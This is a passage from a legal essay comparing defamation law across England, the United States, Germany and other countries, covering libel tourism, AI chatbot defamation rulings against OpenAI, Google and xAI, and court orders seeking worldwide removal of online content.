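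The episode was not libel tourism by Clarke's definition, because bin Mahfouz complained about an English publisher. The counts of foreigners suing foreigners would exclude it for the same reason. When a publisher is based in the strict country, that country's law can affect what it sells abroad without any court extending its jurisdiction.

The second book, by Karen Dawisha, a political scientist in Ohio, argued that Vladimir Putin had built his power on corruption and ties to organized crime. The press declined to publish it in March 2014. Its editor told Dawisha, in correspondence printed by *The Economist*, that the legal risk was too high and that he did not think rewriting could reduce it enough. He said the decision had nothing to do with the quality of her research. Simon & Schuster published *Putin's Kleptocracy* in the United States that September.

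English law seems to have strongly affected the English publisher in both cases, but its effect on American readers differed greatly between them. Dawisha still had her manuscript, knew why the press had refused it and could offer it to a publisher with less to fear. Burr and Collins had to find a new publisher for a book that their first one had just apologized for. For *Putin's Kleptocracy*, competition between publishers in different countries did most of what a shield law is supposed to do.

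### What Parliament changed in 2013

Cambridge turned Dawisha down less than three months after the Defamation Act 2013 came into force, so the reform did not reassure everyone. Section 1 of the Act requires claimants to show that a statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must prove this from the statement's actual effects, not from damaging words alone. A claimant in Ehrenfeld's case would now have to show that 23 copies had seriously harmed his reputation or were likely to.

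Section 9 addresses libel tourism by requiring the court to consider every place where the statement appeared and to decline the case unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to hear it. Previously, claimants could limit their claim to the damage done in England, and a judge who looked only at that damage would naturally find England suitable. The government's consultation paper gave the example of a statement published 100,000 times in Australia and 5,000 times in England, a case that would normally be heard in Australia. Judges may also weigh other factors, such as whether the claimant would get a fair hearing elsewhere.

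Section 9 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013 has stopped at least one prominent claim. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who said he had invented Bitcoin, sued the investor Roger Ver for calling him a fraud in a video and a tweet. The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case in 2020. Another court later found that Wright was not Bitcoin's inventor.

Section 9 never protected people who live in Britain, and claimants have used this gap. The Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin objected to articles by Bellingcat, an investigative group based in the Netherlands, and sued its British founder, Eliot Higgins, over tweets about them. According to the New Statesman, the case collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it left Higgins with £70,000 in costs. Arron Banks, a British political donor, sued the journalist Carole Cadwalladr over a talk she gave for TED, the American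 conference organizer, and won damages on appeal. Wragg observes that Banks would not in practice have won any remedy against TED in the United States. Both claimants chose the defendant an English court could reach, much as Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted.

The section originally also excluded defendants based in the EU, Iceland, Norway or Switzerland, because European rules decided where people could sue them. That exclusion ended when Britain left the European system at the end of 2020. A Swedish or Romanian publisher now has the same protection in England as an American one.

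Claim numbers do not show whether the Act worked. Official figures put new defamation claims in London at about 140 in 2013 and about 230 in 2014, the Act's first year. Claims fell to just over 110 in 2016, then climbed above 300 in 2019. They had also dropped from 298 in 2009 to 158 in 2010, without any change in the law. The figures also combine Facebook disputes between neighbors with billionaires' suits against foreign newspapers. Wragg sees a substantial shift in favor of defendants, while the New Statesman says the reforms had limited effect.

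### Measures against abusive suits in 2026

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, British ministers promised to stop oligarchs from using the courts against journalists. So far, Parliament has passed only narrow protections. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets a court dismiss a suit early if it concerns information about economic crime, involves conduct meant to cause the defendant more distress or expense than proper litigation would, and is unlikely to succeed. These measures took effect in 2025. They don't protect someone who has accused a powerful man of assault, or an author writing about a politician's war record.

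The New Statesman reports that the government shelved draft measures for a broader law in February 2026 after lobbying by claimants' lawyers, and left them out of the legislative program announced on May 13. In an official strategy, the government promises only to consider a comprehensive approach by 2029. The solicitors' regulator has had little success disciplining lawyers for abusive threats. In December 2025, a tribunal cleared a Carter-Ruck solicitor over a letter sent on behalf of a cryptocurrency promoter whose business turned out to be a fraud.

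The EU went further with a directive of April 2024, which covers civil cases with a cross-border element and gave member states until May 7, 2026 to adopt the necessary laws. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and can make the claimant provide security for the defendant's costs. The directive also includes a limited shield law, under which member states must refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if the suit would count as manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own law. Someone sued abroad in this way can seek compensation at home, so a French journalist facing an abusive suit in London has a remedy that an English journalist lacks.

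These protections would fit an AI company badly because lawmakers designed them for poor defendants sued by rich claimants. When a mayor sues OpenAI to remove a false claim of a criminal conviction, OpenAI is the richer party and the mayor is plainly trying to assert a right. A billionaire who threatened an AI company over a true answer would look more like the claimants these laws target, but the company would still need to argue that a chatbot's output contributes to public debate.

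### Where AI companies resemble publishers

The largest AI companies have little reason to fear that a libel suit will ruin them. Cormac Kehoe, a freelance reporter whom a property owner sued personally over an investigation, told the New Statesman of being "faced with this prospect of financial ruin". Losing £4.5 million would barely affect Google's finances, though smaller companies that build products on someone else's model may face the same threat as Kehoe. Companies that can afford to fight may still choose not to. Cambridge University Press belongs to one of the richest universities in Europe, but it gave up both books after comparing the risk with what a single title was worth, and a single chatbot answer is worth far less than a book.

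Insurance is likely to work differently for chatbots too. A publisher's insurer can ask for a lawyer to read the manuscript and require changes to particular pages. Nobody can read a chatbot's answers before users do, so an insurer can judge only the model's general behavior. An insurer that wants less risk will probably ask for a model that says less about people's crimes, which affects far more subjects than deleting a paragraph about bin Mahfouz.

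The judges' reassurance to Dow Jones also doesn't hold for AI. *Barron's* knew it was writing about a man in Melbourne and could have consulted an Australian lawyer. An AI company doesn't know in advance whom its model will mention, or to which reader, so having to check the law of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe is a much more realistic worry for it than it was for a magazine.

AI companies may also be open to libel claims for longer than publishers are. The 2013 Act introduced a single publication rule, under which the one-year period for suing over an article normally runs from the day it first appeared. Before that, every visit to an online archive could give rise to a new claim. A model that writes a new answer for each user may bring that problem back, because there is no first publication from which to count the year, though a court could decide that repeated answers are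 substantially the same statement. A company that expects many complaints has some reason to fight the early ones to discourage the rest, but it has equally good reason to avoid them all with a single change that makes the model more cautious.

The greatest difference is that a chatbot's answer has no author to defend it. Burr and Collins defended their work after their publisher had abandoned it. Paul Radu, a Romanian journalist whom an Azerbaijani politician sued in London, fought the case until it settled in 2020 on terms favorable to him. Authors keep notes, know their sources and care what happens to the text. The Ministry of Justice's *Defamation Bill* (2012), an assessment of the reform's likely effects, found that website hosts usually deleted material as soon as someone complained, because they could not tell whether it was defamatory. The ministry had no figures on how often this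 happened. Its remedy was for the host to pass the complaint to the author, who could then choose to defend the text.

An AI company has nobody to pass the complaint to. In the case of the mayor with the lost court file, it could ask the newspaper that first reported the conviction, but the newspaper has no duty to help and may not want to draw attention to an old story. No one will take a deleted answer to another company, as Dawisha took her manuscript to New York. But a rival's model was probably trained on the same newspaper archive, and it may still report the conviction to readers who think to ask, unless the rival has received the same letter.

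## Who is liable when an AI system defames someone, country by country

American and German courts have begun to decide whether a company is liable when its AI model invents an accusation against someone. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, and a Delaware judge let a case against Google go ahead in 2026. In Germany, courts in Hamburg, Munich and Aachen have all banned false AI statements since September 2025. The two countries' laws lead to similar results when a company knows a statement is false and leaves it up, but to sharply different results when nobody can establish the truth or when the reader never believed the answer.

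### A reader who knew better

A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who speaks for the group in the media, of embezzling its money. Riehl sat on the group's board and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the information his version of ChatGPT had. Within 90 minutes, he established that ChatGPT had invented the accusation.

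Walters lost a defamation suit against OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. As Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court rejected the claim on meaning, fault and damages, any one of which would have been enough to defeat it.

To decide whether the answer had a defamatory meaning, the court asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken it as a statement of fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that answers could be wrong, so such a reader would have checked the answer before believing it.

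Walters had to show at least that OpenAI was negligent, but he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in its position would have done. He argued instead that releasing a model known to invent facts was negligent. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Walters also counted as a public figure, partly because his program drew an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment, so he had to prove actual malice too. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters did not challenge this.

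Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered no damages. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. Presumed damages would have required proof of actual malice, since the accusation involved a matter of public concern.

Goldman thinks the suit was too weak to be much of a guide to future cases, and adds that if a disclaimer were always enough, "this litigation genre is moot." The ruling on meaning depends heavily on Riehl's inside knowledge of the group, and a stranger looking up Walters might well have believed the answer. The negligence ruling could matter more because it doesn't depend on the reader. It judges a developer by its industry's standard of care, which Goldman observes is more or less set by a company as large as OpenAI. If other courts agree, American law gives a company a reason to be about as careful as its competitors, but little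 reason to restrict its model's statements about people more than they do.

### American claims that have gone further

The activist Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, has had more success. He alleges that Google's chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Adams did not decide whether Google is liable. She wrote that the case might later raise new questions about AI, but ordinary defamation precedents were enough for now.

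Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, for the same reason that the refusals in the Oversight Board's test were. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. If internal documents showed deliberate bias, Starbuck would have a way to prove actual malice that Walters lacked.

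The ruling means Google must now exchange evidence with Starbuck, which in the United States can involve handing over internal documents and letting the other side question its engineers. Google will probably have to pay its own lawyers even if it wins. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that case.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims the kind of losses that Walters did not show. It sued Google in 2025 over AI summaries that wrongly said the state's attorney general had sued it, and it says customers canceled contracts as a result. Unlike Riehl, these customers would have had no special reason to doubt what they read.

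Delaware has become a favored place for political defamation suits. Claims Journal notes that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, is suing the American podcaster Candace Owens there over what he calls a smear campaign against his wife. This is almost the reverse of libel tourism, since a foreign plaintiff has accepted American law, with its high burden of proof, to sue someone in the country where she lives and where he could collect damages. An AI company's property is also mostly in the United States, so a foreigner seeking a large sum from it may have the same reason to sue there.

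### Why Google had to answer for its summary

The Munich case began on January 20, 2026, when someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, the summary above the search results, opened with "Ja" ("yes") and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also mentioned subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

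The publisher and a subsidiary emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced much the same accusations. On February 24 Google asked for more information. By the hearing in April the original text had disappeared, but the companies wanted an order to stop it from coming back.

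German law calls anyone who causes or knowingly contributes to a violation of someone's rights a *Störer*, roughly "interferer", and a court can order a *Störer* to stop without finding them at fault. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited this for search engines, ruling that an operator that merely helps people find other people's pages has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered its summaries.

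LG München I disagreed because Google's system had written something new. The summary answered the user's question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave readers advice. More importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection between the publisher and the dubious businesses. The judges attributed the output to Google because Google had introduced the system and was the only party with any influence over how it worked.

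The judges also thought that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. People need links to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without a summary. A search engine operator can't investigate every page it lists, whereas Google could have compared its summary with the sources without contacting anyone. Finally, the judges reasoned that the publisher could not sue the linked websites for an accusation they had never made, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove.

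Most of this reasoning about search engines would also apply to ChatGPT or Claude, since a chatbot also writes its own answers. The comparison with sources is harder to apply when a chatbot answers from its training without searching the web, because there is no list of pages to compare with the answer. A court could conclude that the company behind the chatbot can't reasonably check such answers, or that it should not offer accusations it has no way of checking.

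Google also argued at the hearing that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges responded by citing a press-law rule that a newspaper is liable for a front-page headline that is false when read alone, even if the article inside corrects it. The summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if readers had to check every link, the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

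The facts differed from those in the Georgia case, so the two rulings may not directly conflict. Riehl had received repeated warnings, while the Munich judges saw none in the text of the summary. A German case about a chatbot with a prominent warning above each answer would better test how far the two countries disagree. Under the press-law rule, the warning probably would not help much, because the judges held that a speaker is not normally excused just because further research could disprove the statement.

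### Who had to prove the truth

The judgment also reduces the uncertainty about who bears the burden of proof in Germany. Grün and Prinz put it on the person who complains, while the Criminal Code puts the risk on the speaker. LG München I applied both rules, depending on how damaging the statement was. In urgent proceedings such as these, a party only has to make the facts credible, for example with a sworn statement, rather than prove them fully.

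Google had to show that four damaging claims were credible: that the publishers kept demanding money after customers had paid, changed names to avoid being traced, withheld purchased digital content, and could not be reached. It cited bad reviews on consumer websites as evidence. The judges found that reviews by unknown users did not make the claims credible, and noted that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. They therefore treated the claims as untrue.

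The summary also made a less harmful claim, connecting the publishers with a debt collection agency. Many respectable companies use one, and the judges did not think the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. That part of the publishers' application failed because they had offered nothing to show the claim was false.

The publishers also failed to get a ban on the claim that they used dubious methods to sell subscriptions and collect debts, because neither summary contained it. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, and the judges held that free speech protects a text from being banned over opinions its readers may form. Because of these two failures, each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google paid the other 80%.

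The judges treated as opinion the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices. German law strongly protects opinions, even unreasonable ones, but this one rested on the false connection with other businesses. The judges also gave less weight to Google's interest in free speech because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. They saw the summaries mainly as a commercial service. By this reasoning, a harsh judgment about a company could be lawful from a journalist but unlawful from a chatbot. AI companies would then have a reason to remove criticism as well as false statements of fact.

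### How far the Munich order reaches

Google had asked the judges to limit any ban to Germany. In paragraph 84, LG München I held that the publishers' claim was "nicht nur auf das Gebiet der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zu beschränken" (not to be limited to the territory of Germany alone). The court's narrow reason was that the EU regulation that gave it jurisdiction over a cross-border dispute also requires other member states to recognize its decision.

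This reasoning supports giving the judgment effect in Vienna or Dublin but not in Chicago. The part of the judgment that sets out the ban names no territory, so the publishers could perhaps try to have Google fined over a search made in the United States. The reasoning would give them little help, because it is based entirely on rules that bind EU members. To enforce the ban in an American court, they would also have to deal with the SPEECH Act.

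Even within the EU, the order is a weak example of German law governing another country, because the accusation was false and Google had its own reasons to correct it.

The penalty may influence Google's response more than the territorial wording does. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. If Google does not pay, or if the court prefers custody to a fine, members of its management can be held for up to six months, with a maximum of two years in total. Google argued that an update had already removed the text, but it had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and the judges thought its algorithms might produce them again. Google therefore has to keep certain statements out of answers that vary from one search to the next. The safest way would be to block anything that links the publisher with fraud, including any true report in the future.

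Google said on June 12 that it would appeal and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026). The order is preliminary, so a higher court could still reject its reasoning, but other judges have already begun to use it.

### From Hamburg to Aachen

On September 23, 2025, eight months before the Munich judgment, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against Elon Musk's company xAI. It banned a false statement about the German campaign group Campact that xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, xAI had to prove the statement was true but submitted nothing on the point. A defendant that offers no evidence will lose under most rules, so the case doesn't show how the court would have treated a serious defense.

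The Hamburg judges saw no sign that users would discount a claim because a chatbot had made it. They thought the opposite more likely, since Grok had presented its statements as based on facts. They were considering the ordinary users of X, whereas the Georgia court considered a journalist who had learned to distrust ChatGPT.

The court's reasons for hearing the case would limit libel tourism. It relied on the post being in German, addressing German users and concerning a German association, rather than on the fact that people in Germany can use X and Grok. An American businessman suing there over an English post about his affairs in Texas would have trouble meeting that standard. The Munich court similarly pointed to the publishers' base in the city and to the mostly German-speaking audience. Both courts relied on closer local ties than in the English cases where a few copies of a foreign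 book were enough.

In Frankfurt, a group of doctors used competition law to challenge a Google summary about penis enlargement surgery, arguing that it cost them visitors to their website. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that in September 2025 the court held that it had jurisdiction and that German law applied, but rejected the application. According to PPC Land, the court accepted that a false summary could be unlawful but found that this one was not false.

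The Aachen Regional Court's order of September 24, 2026, comes closest so far to the case of an ordinary person. On August 28, a doctor who had left his post at a university hospital learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in full paragraphs, had attributed to him another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and several employment disputes. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* adds that the criminal case concerned sexual coercion.

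The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also had no effect. Nine days later, the court banned three versions of the text without hearing Google first. The doctor had sworn that the claims were false, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the court followed the Munich reasoning and remarked that Google could easily have checked the claims. The judges thought Google's own AI would have shown that the statements were false if Google had entered the doctor's objections.

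That is an optimistic view of how reliably models check themselves, since Google's AI made the original mistake. But it does suggest a cheap way to handle complaints. A company could have a model compare each disputed statement with its sources and send only the doubtful cases to a person.

Neither the Munich nor the Aachen court decided whether a company is liable before anyone complains. The Munich judges said a company might have to check only after a warning, but Google had received one in that case and two in the Aachen case. German courts may also come to disagree about Google's summaries. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, finds that the Munich judgment and a Berlin decision about the same feature take different approaches. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and imitation perfumes, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich court on personal reputation.

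### England, Canada and Australia

English law could be severe for AI companies, because a defendant must prove that a statement is true and a claimant need not show fault. However, the claimant must first establish that the company published the statement, and older cases about search engines make this uncertain. In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), a distance-learning company sued Google over search excerpts that called one of its courses a scam. The High Court held that Google had not published the excerpts, because its software had produced them without human input.

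The Munich judges decided the other way on a similar accusation, but a search excerpt copies a few words from a page, while an AI summary consists of new sentences. An English claimant would rely on that difference, and could also cite *Tamiz v. Google* (2013), in which the Court of Appeal thought Google might become a publisher of blog comments if it left them up after a complaint. A company that ignored a specific warning would therefore be in a weaker position in England too.

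Australia and Canada also make the defendant prove truth, and their courts have ruled on search results and links. In 2018 the High Court of Australia let Milorad Trkulja continue his suit against Google over search results that mixed his picture with those of Melbourne criminals. In 2022 the same court held that Google had not published a newspaper article just by linking to it. Canada's Supreme Court had ruled similarly on links in 2011. The rulings on links protect services that point to other people's words, so a chatbot that writes its own has little claim to that protection.

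Brian Hood's threatened suit against OpenAI never produced a ruling that would settle the question of liability in Australia. The harm was more obvious in Canada, where a First Nation in Nova Scotia canceled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025 after a Google summary confused him with a sex offender. Unlike Walters, someone in MacIsaac's position could show that the error caused a loss.

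### One false sentence in Georgia, Leeds and Aachen

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a local dentist, and it answers, "She was convicted of assaulting a patient in 2019." The person convicted was another dentist with the same surname. The patient believes the answer and cancels an appointment. The dentist complains twice to the company that makes the chatbot, but it does nothing. The company is American, but the dentist and the patient live in the same town, which may be in Georgia, England or Germany.

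In Georgia, the dentist must prove the sentence false, which she can do with court records. Because she is a private person, she needs to show only negligence. The Walters ruling favors the company for answers given before her complaint, but ignoring two specific warnings is much better evidence of carelessness than Walters had. The canceled appointment counts as a loss. The company may invoke Section 230, although that defense is weak if the sentence is the company's own. She would probably win some money after a long case, but she would be unlikely to get an early order to remove the sentence, because American courts rarely ban speech before a trial.

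In Leeds, the company would have to prove that the dentist had been convicted, which it could not do, and its lack of fault would be no defense. The dentist would still have to show that the company was a publisher and that the sentence had caused or was likely to cause serious harm. One canceled appointment may not be enough, even with so grave an accusation. She would want to know how many other people had received the same answer, but only the company has those records. The rule against libel tourism would not stop her from suing, since she lives and works in England, but the cost of a trial might.

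In Aachen, she could expect much the same result as the doctor, who obtained an order 27 days after learning of the mistake. She would need a sworn statement and proof that the answer had appeared, but would not have to show negligence or the loss of a patient. The sentence would have to be removed, though compensation would be less certain.

Small changes to the facts separate the three countries further.

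| What changes | Georgia | Leeds | Aachen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably damages, if she proves negligence | Probably damages, if the company is a publisher and the harm is serious | An order within weeks, perhaps without compensation |
| The patient did not believe the answer | She probably loses, as Walters did | She probably loses for lack of serious harm | She can still get an order |
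| The company corrects the answer after the first complaint | She probably loses for lack of negligence | She can still sue over earlier answers that caused serious harm | She may get an order unless the company promises to pay a penalty for any repeat |
| Nobody can establish whether she was convicted | She loses | The company loses if it is a publisher and the harm is serious | The company probably loses |

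A company that has ignored a complaint about a provably false sentence now faces some legal risk in all three places. Before the Starbuck ruling, it might have expected to end most American cases early. It has less reason to expect that now, so if it corrects a sentence for American users after a German complaint, the correction is weaker evidence that German law determines what those users see.

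The last row shows the same conflict between laws as the case of the mayor with the lost court file. The company could keep the answer available in Georgia but would have to remove it in England and probably in Germany. A German court might, however, give an old newspaper report more credit than the anonymous reviews that Google relied on in Munich.

The third row could affect far more answers. If companies have to act only after a complaint, they can wait for the dentist's letter and deal with one sentence. If the higher German courts decide that companies are responsible from the first false answer, they will have to prevent mistakes about people they have never heard of, which gives them more reason to make their models cautious in general. In Google's appeal, the ruling on complaints may therefore matter more to users outside Europe than any ruling on territory.

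## Court orders meant to apply worldwide

The Munich ban rested on EU rules, and the judges did not claim to decide what Americans read. Other courts and regulators have issued orders meant to apply worldwide, in disputes over search results, Facebook posts and videos. The companies have usually responded by blocking the material only in the country that complained, which has so far been little burden to them.

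### The French order against Yahoo

The court order in *LICRA v. Yahoo*, the dispute over Nazi memorabilia that opens Goldsmith and Wu's book, concerned only France, although the case has a reputation as a French attempt to censor the world. In May 2000 a Paris judge told Yahoo to prevent people in France from reaching the auctions, and later asked three experts whether this was possible. They estimated that Yahoo could recognize about 70% of users in France by their network addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people to state their nationality. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that. He apparently would have accepted an imperfect block. Yahoo instead banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions for everyone and described this as its own decision.

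Yahoo had meanwhile asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable. The judge agreed in 2001 that enforcing it would violate the First Amendment. But in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit by six votes to five without settling that question. Three of the six judges thought the American court had no power over the French groups that had sued. The other three thought the dispute was not ready for a decision, partly because Yahoo had already changed its policy and nobody was trying to collect the penalty.

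### Google and the distributor who disappeared

The best example of a worldwide order that survived every appeal in its own country comes from a trade secrets case. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor of relabeling its products and using its confidential designs to build a competing product. The distributor ignored court orders, left the province and went on selling online. Google removed 345 of the distributor's web pages from its Canadian search site, but the distributor moved its offers to new pages. In 2014 a judge ordered Google to drop the distributor's websites from its search results everywhere.

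The Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017) upheld the order. Seven of the nine judges agreed that removing the results from google.ca alone was not enough, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada grants worldwide injunction* (2017). They reasoned that a court with power over a company can control what it does anywhere if the injunction would not work otherwise. Google could easily make the change from wherever it ran its search engine. Torys' *SCC Upholds Worldwide Ban on Certain Search Results* (2017) adds that the majority saw little threat to free expression because the websites were breaking several court orders.

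The majority also allowed Google to ask the Canadian courts to change the order. Google first sued in California, where a federal judge relied on Section 230 to block enforcement in the United States in late 2017. Equustek did not defend that suit. Google then took the American ruling to British Columbia and asked the court to lift the worldwide order. The judge refused in 2018 because the American ruling held that Google did not have to remove the results in the United States, but did not find that removing them would break American law.

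Under this reasoning, it is very hard for a company to use the First Amendment as a defense in a foreign court. American speech law allows a company to publish but almost never requires it to, so a company that obeys a stricter country's order will rarely break American law.

Under the effective governance test, *Equustek* is a stronger example than Yahoo. Google fought the order, so its own preference doesn't explain the change, and American law would not have produced it. To whatever extent Google obeyed outside Canada, a Canadian court decided what people elsewhere could find. But most countries punish the theft of trade secrets, and the court's majority stressed that it was not dealing with disputed speech. Its approval is therefore weak support for an order to remove an unproven report about a mayor.

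### Two EU judgments nine days apart

In 2019 the EU's highest court decided two separate disputes about worldwide removal, though people sometimes treat them as a single ruling in favor of it. The first concerned the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the EU ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wanted Google to drop such links from every version of its search engine. Google refused, and the CNIL fined it €100,000 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019).

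The court found no general duty under EU law to remove the links worldwide. Google had to remove them from the versions of its search engine for all EU countries, and prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. But EU law did not forbid worldwide removal, and the court left national authorities free to order it "where appropriate" (IPPT, *Google v CNIL*, 2019). They must first weigh the person's privacy against the public's freedom of information.

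European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) argues that this passage takes away much of Google's victory, because any national authority or court in the EU could now try to order worldwide removal. Zalnieriute (2020) also says the ruling was less of a win for Google than many had thought. The passage did not help the CNIL in this dispute, however, as France's highest administrative court annulled the penalty in 2020.

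The second judgment arose from an Austrian case, in which a Facebook user had posted insults about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of the Greens in parliament. An Austrian court told Facebook to stop publishing her photograph alongside such insults. Facebook disabled access to the comments only in Austria, according to Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its press release on the judgment, *EU law does not preclude a host provider such as Facebook* (2019), that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the national court takes account of international law.

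The court did not itself order Facebook to remove anything, and it did not say what international law allows. Both judgments leave the decision to national law, so a company may face different rulings in Vienna, Paris and Munich. The Austrian dispute resembles the mayor's more than *Equustek* does, because it concerned a politician's reputation and a harsh opinion that many democracies would protect.

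### An order in Delhi without a penalty

India produced the broadest order of the group. Swami Ramdev, a yoga teacher who built a large consumer goods business, objected to videos based on a book about him. The Delhi High Court had already restrained the book as apparently defamatory. Facebook, Google and Twitter were willing to block the videos in India, but he wanted them removed worldwide. On October 23, 2019, the court ruled that Indian courts can order worldwide removal of unlawful content uploaded from network addresses in India, according to Barata's *Ramdev v. Facebook, Inc. (2019)*. For videos uploaded from abroad, the platforms only had to block access in India.

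The distinction at least ties the order to something that happened in India. The order would still affect readers elsewhere, because a critic in Mumbai would lose the foreign audience that a critic in London would keep.

Facebook appealed within days. The judges who admitted the appeal refused to suspend the order, but Ramdev could not bring contempt proceedings for disobeying it while the appeal was pending, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi HC admits Facebook appeal against global takedown of content*. Google and Twitter also appealed, and all three companies were still protected from contempt proceedings in March 2022, according to PTI's *Delhi HC to hear on May 10 pleas by FB Twitter Google* (2022). In *Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors*, Palli (2025) postponed the hearing again in February 2025 because the companies' lawyer was unavailable.

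More than six years after he won the right to worldwide removal, Ramdev settled for a narrower request in a new suit over AI-generated videos and fake endorsements. The Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev versus John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026) records that he first asked for a worldwide ban, then limited the request to India because the appeal in his earlier case was still undecided.

### A stabbing video and an intimate image

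On April 15, 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked platforms to remove an 11-second video of the attack. Meta and Reddit deleted the posts she identified, according to her *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X blocked 65 posts for users with Australian network addresses and left them up for everyone else. The commissioner obtained a temporary injunction ordering X to hide the posts from all users.

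Three weeks later Kennett (2024), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, refused to extend the injunction. He accepted much of the commissioner's argument, including that the law was meant to keep such material from everyone physically in Australia, that many Australians use VPNs, and that only worldwide removal would stop them all from seeing the posts. But the law required X to take "all reasonable steps", and he did not think Parliament had meant this to include deciding what the rest of the world could watch. He relied on the comity of nations, the respect that states owe to one another's authority. Experts for both sides also agreed that an American court would not enforce the injunction.

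Kennett was interpreting one statute at an early stage of the case, which the commissioner dropped in June 2024 before a final ruling. Kennett left open the possibility that Parliament could grant a worldwide power if it said so clearly. British Columbia's legislature seemed to have done this in its Intimate Images Protection Act, which lets a tribunal order internet companies to delete an intimate image shared without consent.

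In March 2025 the tribunal ordered the deletion of an intimate image of a woman it calls TR. X could not block the image by province, so it blocked it across Canada, which put people in Ontario under British Columbia's rule. The image remained visible in other countries. In September Regehr (2025) imposed the maximum penalty of 100,000 Canadian dollars in *Re X Corp*. He wrote that "geofencing is really not a solution at all", because TR had to live knowing that most of the world could still see the image. X had given no technical reason for refusing to delete it, and X removed posts that broke its own rules. X asked a court to review the decision, and the province's attorney general, Sharma (2025), said she was "deeply disturbed" by the challenge.

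TR then asked for a second penalty, and on November 2, 2026, the same adjudicator reached a different conclusion. This time X had submitted detailed evidence, including an American legal expert's opinion that the image would not be illegal in the United States. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that Regehr found X had still not met the order's strict terms but had made "every reasonable effort" by blocking the image in Canada. A passage about governing a foreign company's operations abroad, quoted in The Canadian Press' *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined* (2026), closely resembles Kennett's reasoning.

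The two reports differ on the first penalty. The Canadian Press writes that Regehr reversed it, while Steacy describes only the refusal of a further penalty and says that no ruling on X's court challenge had appeared. Penalties go to the province, so TR would not have received the money either way. X also asked that TR pay its legal fees of roughly US$119,000. Regehr refused, but the request would make most people hesitate to bring a similar claim.

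### Whether one court should decide for everyone

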